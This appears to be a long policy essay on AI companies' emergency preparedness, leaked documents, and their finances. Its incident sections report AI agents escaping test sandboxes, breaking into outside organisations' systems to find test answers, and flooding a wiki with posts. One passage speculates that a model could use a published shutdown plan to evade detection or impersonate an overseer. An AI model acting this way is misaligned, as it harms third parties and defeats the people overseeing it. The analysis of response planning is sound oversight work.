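### Anthropic's confidential bill

A week after the Axios story, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Politico had the text and three anonymous sources who knew about the lobbying, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine, so the evidence for what it contained doesn't depend on the anonymous sources.

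Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, the same thresholds as in California's SB 53. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would check each developer's models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

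Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, and found it weaker. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also override some state AI laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credited it with good rules on company security and with ways of handling a containment failure.

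Anthropic's explanations of its draft bill have been somewhat inconsistent. In October a spokesperson told Politico that "this bill" represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then said the draft translated the company's public framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

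Dario Amodei, the chief executive, went further on 7 December, saying that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it himself. His team had gone beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that if Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass a bill, he would have read every word twice and probably published it, as reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. The spokesperson had not described the draft as a minor piece of work when it leaked, though Amodei may be right that it was.

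This planning was probably not self-censorship, for the most part. Anthropic had already published the framework, so the public knew its proposals existed, and lobbyists routinely keep draft wording private while they negotiate. The leak revealed the terms. Anthropic had said publicly that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and critics who could now check the draft against that condition thought it fell short.

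The draft also comes closer than anything else in these leaks to a response plan, although it is a plan for the government rather than for Anthropic. It specifies who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. Cimino wanted the court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. Outsiders found this weakness within days of publication, and Anthropic agreed that the power to block a model would be useless if the bar for using it were too high. If the text had stayed confidential, only a few congressional offices could have raised the problem.

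### Findings that institutions held back

Two reports in the technology magazine WIRED describe institutions that did not want to publish awkward research they held. Neither report concerns any of the four outcomes, but both show how an organisation can suppress an analysis without formally banning it.

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's potential economic harm and preferred findings that showed benefits (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue*, 2025). Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left the company that September, and at least one other member of his team had also left. In a farewell message, Cunningham told colleagues that the team was caught between doing real research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing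 Company of Silencing Research*).

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. But he argued that OpenAI also puts AI into the world, so people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes", and it should build solutions as well as raise problems.

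Cunningham's message carries more weight than the anonymous claims because he wrote it for colleagues who knew the facts and could have contradicted him. It is still one person's judgement of a team's direction, and the coverage doesn't identify any study that OpenAI refused to release. OpenAI did publish on the subject in 2023, in a paper on which occupations AI was most likely to affect. Kwon's memo reasonably describes what a responsible company should do. But if researchers must offer a solution with each problem, they could find it hardest to publish on problems that nobody can solve yet, such as permanent loss of control.

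Earlier departures lend the account some support. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described under his own name a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can (Fortune, 2024). He said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Two months later Miles Brundage resigned, and the company broke up the AGI Readiness team he had led, which included a group of economic researchers (Fortune, 2024). Brundage wanted more freedom to publish, but he left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his work outside the company.

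In the autumn of 2024, participants in a red-teaming exercise for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for technical standards, attacked several AI systems to find their weaknesses and wrote up what they found. NIST never published the report. One participant confirmed this on a personal page, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that the date was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions.

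Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED what the participant had left unstated, that officials had withheld the findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government was only part of the explanation.

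If the anonymous sources are right, officials acted on a guess about what their next bosses would dislike, without needing an order from the new administration. The guess may have been wrong, since the AI action plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025 called for much the same kind of red-teaming. But the administration also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework for managing AI risks, so the officials had some reason to worry.

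### People who left OpenAI

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI works by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He cited an incident in which OpenAI's own agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face. He argued that developers should instead run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI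 Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) collects the main quotations. Robinson repeated the criticism a week later on American public radio, in Simon's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security in its test environments and improving its monitoring. OpenAI had recently cancelled a model after tests revealed safety problems, and had stopped training its most advanced ones. This is consistent with Robinson's essay, which described how the company normally worked, because a company that works by trial and error can still stop after something goes wrong.

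He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". This explanation for the lack of planning differs from most that economists and lawyers would offer, because it doesn't involve fear of lenders, juries or leaks. If he is right, some plans are missing because nobody had time to write them, and legal protection for candid documents would do little to help. A company can choose how fast it works, though, and managers who leave no time for awkward questions may not mind that nobody asks them.

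Robinson's testimony is the best in this group because he wrote it himself, under his own name. It is limited as evidence about response plans. He knew what went into OpenAI's public safety reports, but he may not have seen the security team's procedures or a memo for the board, and he never says in the quoted passages that such plans do not exist. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and insisted that the decision to speak was his alone.

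Two days before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said publicly that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Journal's unnamed sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). The Journal later named the researchers, again citing anonymous sources.

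Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was or who received it, and that early coverage carried no statement from the researchers. The information could have been evidence of a hidden danger, or commercially valuable material of no public interest. Without knowing which, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing whistleblowers or enforcing an ordinary rule. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their own managers, but it does not cover handing documents to a private research group.

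### How far to trust leaks

| Case | What documents or named people establish | What rests on unnamed people |
|---|---|---|
| "Day after" exercises | OpenAI holds preparedness exercises | What the executives expect and how they are preparing |
| Anthropic's bill | The full text and the company's explanations | Some details of the lobbying |
| OpenAI's economic research | One economist's complaint and an executive's reply | A general reluctance to publish bad news |
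| NIST report | The report exists and NIST did not publish it | The political motive |
| Robinson's resignation | His own account and OpenAI's answer | Nothing important |
| Dismissals at OpenAI | Three people left after mishandling information, by OpenAI's account | Who received the information |

Documents and named witnesses can show that something exists more easily than they can show motive, and a claim of self-censorship in planning is a claim about motive. In the NIST case, the participant's page proves that an unpublished report exists, but the officials might have held it back because it was late or because it described attacks that still worked. Only the anonymous sources rule out those explanations.

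Repetition can make a thinly sourced claim look well supported. TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all covered the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny found that all four had based their reports on the Journal's, so the five articles relied on one set of sources.

Leaks are a skewed sample of what institutions write, because people mostly leak what will do damage. Suppose AI companies hold 100 private documents about their own possible failure, of which 20 are alarming and 80 show competent preparation. If each alarming document has a 10 per cent chance of leaking and each of the others has a 1 per cent chance, an average of 2 alarming documents and 0.8 competent ones would leak. About 71 per cent of the leaked documents would be alarming, compared with 20 per cent of all the documents.

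A leaked response plan would prove that at least one company had written one, but outsiders can infer almost nothing from the absence of such a leak, because competent documents so seldom leak.

Resignations are also a skewed sample. Contented employees seldom explain in public why they stay, and they often own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice came to light after Kokotajlo declined to sign. Much of the testimony in this period concerns OpenAI, which may mean that OpenAI plans less well than its rivals, or only that its former employees talk more.

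Some leaks are deliberate, because the owner of a secret plan can benefit from people hearing about it, as with plans for a Greek exit in 2015. An AI executive might tell a reporter about disaster planning to look responsible, or to frighten Congress into acting. An opponent of Anthropic's bill might have given it to Politico to defeat it, and so might someone who wanted a tougher one. Nobody has produced evidence of either. Whoever released these documents chose when to do it, as did whoever leaked Google's 2023 memo and the Pentagon's war assessment. A deliberate leak can still be accurate, and the text of the bill was genuine whatever the leaker wanted. But an unnamed executive's prediction of a disaster within a year is much weaker evidence if the executive gains from alarm.

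When companies punish leaks, staff may put less of their planning in writing. Those who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over confidential material may raise a worry only in conversation, as the officials behind Plan Z did, or keep it to themselves.

Punishing leakers can also encourage managers to put plans in writing, because they write more freely when they trust their readers. In the invented example of a plan whose leak would cost a company $1 billion, the company gains from writing the plan only if the chance of a leak stays below 1.5 per cent. If each reader has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the company can show it to one person. If the threat of dismissal cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent, the company can show it to seven. That might be enough for a board of directors, but the engineers who would have to cut the power to a datacentre still would not have seen the plan.

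## A developer or government losing control of an AI system

OpenAI has a written plan for responding to AI safety incidents. The plan is private, but the company describes it in two pages of a document it publishes to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI has published far more about preventing loss of control than about what would happen afterwards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, and outsiders can now compare what the companies had published with what their staff did.

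### Estimates, prevention and response

A document about loss of control may estimate how likely it is, describe measures to prevent it, or set out who does what after it has happened, and the title doesn't always make clear which. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is mainly a system for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding which protections a model needs before release. In the 2024 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used "response plan" to mean the protections it would choose once tests showed a model nearing a dangerous level of ability. The company may carry out such a plan in response to a test result even if nothing has gone wrong.

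Companies publish a good deal of their risk estimation. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of loss-of-control risk. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow situations that testers set up with heavy prompting. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. The company says it also estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, but the framework gives no figures.

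They publish even more about prevention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for securing models against theft and sabotage, preventing dangerous uses, keeping models from causing harm on their own, and helping policymakers manage the risks. When the large developers release a major model, they usually publish a "system card" that reports test results and describes the model's safeguards.

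This emphasis on prevention is reasonable up to a point, because preventing an escape is better than responding to one and, as Gruetzemacher argues, no response is possible in the worst cases. But most of what could go wrong before then is recoverable, and a long risk report gives no guidance to an engineer who finds a model somewhere it shouldn't be.

### What developers have published about response

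A useful response plan would specify at least who may order a shutdown, who must be told about the incident and how quickly, what happens to customers who depend on the system, and when the state takes charge.

OpenAI's outline partly answers the second question. Staff may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator or the press. The full plan, which is private, contains procedures for deciding whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams then investigate, contain the incident if necessary and look for its cause. OpenAI promises to report to the authorities within legal deadlines. The outline doesn't name a person or office with the power to order a shutdown, and it doesn't cover customers or a handover to the government. The full plan may well cover all of this.

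In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for pausing training, responding to a security incident involving a model's weights, and restricting access to a released model in an emergency. It also promised exercises to test whether staff were ready. OpenAI had recommended safety drills at least once a year in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, so that staff could practise their default responses. Google DeepMind has said since February 2025 that it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

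These are promises to have procedures, and a reader cannot tell from them whether the procedures would work. The promises are still useful because employees and regulators can ask whether the company kept them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. Agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out of that environment, cooperated with one another, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

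OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating in unauthorised ways and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test, and the staff on call advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down, repaired it, and let testing resume on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

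Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff connected the agents with the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and published the full technical report on 26 August. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

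OpenAI's agents acted outside its control, but staff could stop them once they understood what was happening. They began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use, this is closer to a deviation than to bounded loss of control. The incident was more serious because the agents had been reaching the internet unnoticed for eleven days before the alert, and because staff were slow to find every copy. By 23 July staff had reported all work with that family of models shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. The incident therefore tested detection and containment, but not what a company would do if a system resisted being shut down.

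It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its plan. In its account of the initial response, the company describes an effort across all departments, with regular reports to executives, but does not compare what people did with what the plan required. It does mention the plan when listing improvements. OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misaligned behaviour, set severity levels that require staff to escalate, specify which teams must take part, and "clarify decision rights", including the rights to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve a restart. So the private plan apparently did not make clear enough, even to people who could read it, who could order a shutdown in a case like this.

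That unclear authority probably mattered more than any technical limit. Suppose that stopping a test wastes $200,000 of computing, while letting a runaway test continue would cost $50 million. The company should stop the test whenever it thinks the chance of a runaway is above 0.4 per cent. An engineer on call at the weekend is likely to wait for much stronger evidence, because the engineer has to justify the $200,000 on Monday and may not have heard what another team saw a month earlier. If managers had agreed on a rule beforehand, the engineer would not have to judge. Some members of Congress want to require AI developers to have a "kill switch", but a law that required only the switch would not have changed what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI could have stopped the run and its staff decided not to.

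### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two affected organisations the company managed to reach had not noticed anything.

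Anthropic missed a fourth case in this search. The incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer found it | Affected organisations heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
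| Anthropic's first three disclosures | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth disclosure | January | August | Before publication | After 31 August |

Both companies told the public within about a week of discovering the incidents, except in the case Anthropic found later. The long delays came before discovery. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the writers complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time, and the company did not claim otherwise. The episode also shows the gap between the private and social value of disclosure. OpenAI took the embarrassment of going first, and within six days organisations that had nothing to do with OpenAI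 learned of break-ins they had missed.

Anthropic's July account described its actions day by day but did not mention a response plan or say whether it had told any public authority. It may have had a plan and told an authority. SB 53's category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury, so it would not have applied to a break-in that hurt nobody.

Publishing quickly also led Anthropic to make a mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew much of that account. It concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased towards reading the evidence in ways that let them continue, and it admitted relying too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Claude Mythos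 5 worried the company most because it kept taking harmful actions in reruns even after researchers made it clearer that the targets were real. The early account was wrong in the company's favour, but waiting for the full study would have left the affected organisations and other developers uninformed for weeks. A good response plan would provide a fast notice of what happened and a later explanation of why.

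Anthropic has since published some response measures, at least for tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a model's action when the model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person. The company has asked outside testers of its less restricted models to follow a similar rule. This gives software the authority to order a stop, which is sensible when agents can do a lot of damage before an engineer can respond. But the rule works only if the monitor detects the behaviour. Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

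Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks and that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Both companies risked falling behind competitors by pausing, which is good evidence that they will stop when they are alarmed. Withdrawing a model that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day would be much harder. OpenAI reported no effect on its products, so the incident did not show what would happen to customers if a model were withdrawn.

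### An incident that OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI's agents had also been writing to outside websites. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by the agents on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

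It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. Filling a neglected website with messages does little damage, but it shows that agents can act where nobody intended, an early warning of the kind OpenAI had failed to recognise in May and June.

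OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will track, investigate and disclose such behaviour. It also released six reports on cases from the previous six months. The framework is a voluntary commitment to disclose incidents after they happen. Hiding an incident would now be more embarrassing because OpenAI has said what it ought to report, but the framework leaves open how the company will contain the next one.

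### What governments have prepared

Government bodies that check developers' safety can also lose control of an AI system. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. To its credit, the institute disclosed the incident itself.

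For wider emergencies, some of the most detailed public work comes from outside government. A 2025 RAND report on emergency preparedness for loss of control divided the task into detecting an incident, escalating it to people with the authority to act, and containing it. In a separate RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a wave of cyberattacks that an AI system might have launched. The best response depended heavily on whether a foreign state or an AI acting on its own was responsible. The Hugging Face case suggests that responsibility is hard to establish, because even with both companies investigating, it took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to determine whose agents were involved. If an attack hit a power grid, officials might have to choose between retaliating against a country and contacting a developer long before they knew which was right.

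Governments tend to fit AI into existing categories in their official documents. The British government's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, gives a reasonable worst-case scenario for each acute emergency and describes what responders would need. The 2023 edition instead listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that builds up over time, and in 2025 the government moved chronic risks into a separate publication. The chronic category suits misinformation or lost jobs, but not a runaway agent, which could cause an emergency within hours. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the US administration told agencies to add AI systems to their existing procedures for cyber incidents. Those procedures would have suited the July break-ins quite well, but would be less useful against a system that kept copying itself. Either government may have a classified plan for that.

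Public law gives little idea of when a government would take over from a developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but doesn't let the state switch a model off. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market. That power would be useful against a dangerous product, but is poorly suited to a test going wrong inside an American datacentre. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required the US government to go to court before intervening.

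The Commission has been asking questions since the summer, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that such tests are outside the AI Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company intended its tests to reach the real world. An investigation might usefully establish whether the companies followed their own plans, but it would come months after the event and would not identify whom to contact in Brussels during the next one.

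### Would publishing a plan admit too much?

A developer that publishes a detailed response plan admits that its prevention may fail, just as TEPCO's staff feared that new safety measures would make its plants look unsafe. This is now a weaker reason to withhold a plan, because OpenAI has called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and Anthropic has told investors that its safeguards have failed and may fail again. Neither company would reveal much more by adding that it knows whom to contact in an emergency. A specific plan could still be more awkward than a general admission, because it might show that the company needs six hours to do something that should take six minutes, which regulators and customers would have good reason to want to know.

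When Robinson left OpenAI, he suggested that AI developers should plan openly for failure. Other dangerous industries already do. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made an adequate emergency plan a condition of operating a reactor. Somebody on every shift must have the authority to begin emergency action without asking a manager. Operators must alert state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency, and they hold a full exercise every two years. Much of this planning is public because the people who live nearby need to know what to do. Aviation is less open. Large US airports must have emergency plans and rehearse them at full scale at least every three years, but they do not always publish the plans in full.

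The comparison supports planning more strongly than it supports voluntary publication. Nuclear operators adopted these rules because a regulator imposed them on every plant after an accident, not because they thought candour was good for business. Even under a universal rule, planning could be ruinous. The Long Island Lighting Company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham nuclear plant near New York. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The plant never began commercial operation, and in 1989 the company agreed to close it. An AI developer could reasonably fear the same treatment. Whether Shoreham's closure counts against emergency planning depends on whether the county was right that the area could not be evacuated safely.

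Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be moved to another country by copying its weights. Nuclear operators judge an emergency's severity partly from instruments that measure temperature and radiation, but AI developers have no equally settled measure of how far out of control an agent is. OpenAI was still working out its severity levels in August 2026. A published AI plan would therefore be less reliable than a nuclear one, at least at first, and might become a fantasy document if the company never rehearsed it under bad conditions.

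The most important difference from a reactor is that a capable model might find its published emergency plan online or learn it in training. It could then use the plan to avoid showing the signs that trigger a shutdown, or to impersonate the person who can cancel one. That is a good reason to keep detection methods, network details and passwords secret. Nuclear operators publish much of their emergency planning but keep their defences against armed attack confidential. A developer could likewise disclose which office may stop a system, how soon it will warn the organisations affected and how customers would keep working. It could also disclose when it last held a drill, since a model would gain very little from knowing the date.

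## Financial failure of a leading AI company

An AI company can fail without any accident, because it has to reserve computers years before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over two decades, nearly all of it on computing, while most of its customers can leave with little or no notice. OpenAI has made similarly large promises and loses much more money. Both have plenty of cash for now. If either ran out, somebody would have to decide what happened to its models, the services other organisations had built on them, and its users' data. AI companies don't have to plan for their own failure, as the largest US banks do.

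### What the companies owe, earn and hold

Anthropic left the total of its compute commitments blank in its October S-1, so journalists added up the contracts. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026), Kahn put the total as high as $750 billion (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), and Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. Anthropic disclosed a total of $895.4 billion on 2 November (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026) and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

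Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of the contracts he counted. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers. However, it pays only as they deliver the capacity, as Sean points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), so if a datacentre opens late, Anthropic also pays later.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave at short notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, according to Kahn, which is just over 1 per cent of what it has since promised to spend.

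Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 47 per cent in three months, which Mowshowitz considered a rough patch. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than renting it years ahead. Its net loss of about $80 billion in the first half was mostly an accounting effect, because Anthropic's rising value increased the value of notes that convert into its shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

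Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments before its public offering at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at $131 billion. The offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A rough calculation suggests how long Anthropic could last if its revenue stopped growing or fell. It assumes that the company starts with $200 billion, pays every commitment on schedule, and spends $10 billion a year on everything except computing, which was about its rate in the first half. If Anthropic keeps selling at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, it runs out of money around the end of 2030. If its revenue halves immediately, it runs out in the middle of 2029. Both cases are harsh, since Anthropic could raise more money, renegotiate or sublet some of its capacity. But its commitments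 average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so it has to keep growing to pay for them out of revenue.

Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do worse only about one time in ten. That is fairly cautious for a young company. But he said this before Anthropic signed some of its largest contracts, and outsiders have not seen the forecast behind the plan.

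OpenAI has not published an S-1, so its figures are older and come from shareholder documents that journalists obtained. At the end of 2025, it had committed to pay cloud companies an estimated $665 billion by 2030, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), which cites The Information.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $900.9 billion, to 2045 | $665 billion, to 2030 (at end of 2025) |
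| Cash and short-term investments | $122 billion, before raising $81.3 billion | More than $73 billion (March 2026) |
| Latest quarterly revenue available | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $5.7 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
| Operating loss in that quarter | $0.6 billion | $9.3 billion |

The dates differ by six months, and OpenAI has probably grown a good deal since March, but on these figures it is still the more exposed of the two. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, and expected to use up another $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing in February and raised it to $856 billion in a July presentation.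 OpenAI can revise these spending plans more easily than it can break a contract.

OpenAI had no debt in June, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Having no debt offers less protection than it seems to, because a company can still go bankrupt by failing to pay its rent.

### How one missed payment spreads

Mills notes that the defaults Anthropic warned investors about could force it to repay debts early and lose access to computers. They would spread through cross-default clauses, under which breaking one agreement counts as breaking another. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, misses a $50 million payment to a datacentre owner. Its bank has lent it $2 billion under a contract that treats a missed payment of more than $25 million to anyone else as a default on the loan, so the bank demands its money back. A company that leases chips to Larkfield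 has the same clause and demands its chips back. Within days, Larkfield has more than $2 billion due immediately and has lost the machines it needs to earn anything.

Lenders want these clauses because other creditors may take the cash first if they wait. Creditors don't always use the clauses, though. For example, a landlord who would otherwise have an empty datacentre may accept late payment rather than get nothing.

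Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for chips. The interest rate is 9 per cent, or 13 per cent on notes issued during a contractually defined "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. After four years, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $14.3 billion at the lower rate and $16.7 billion at the higher one. The arrangement saves Anthropic cash in the early years but makes borrowing more expensive when something has gone wrong.

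Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic might not receive that money if its revenue falls short. Anthropic blacked out the targets, which US rules allow for confidential terms that are not material. Investors know that the targets exist but can't tell how close the company is to them.

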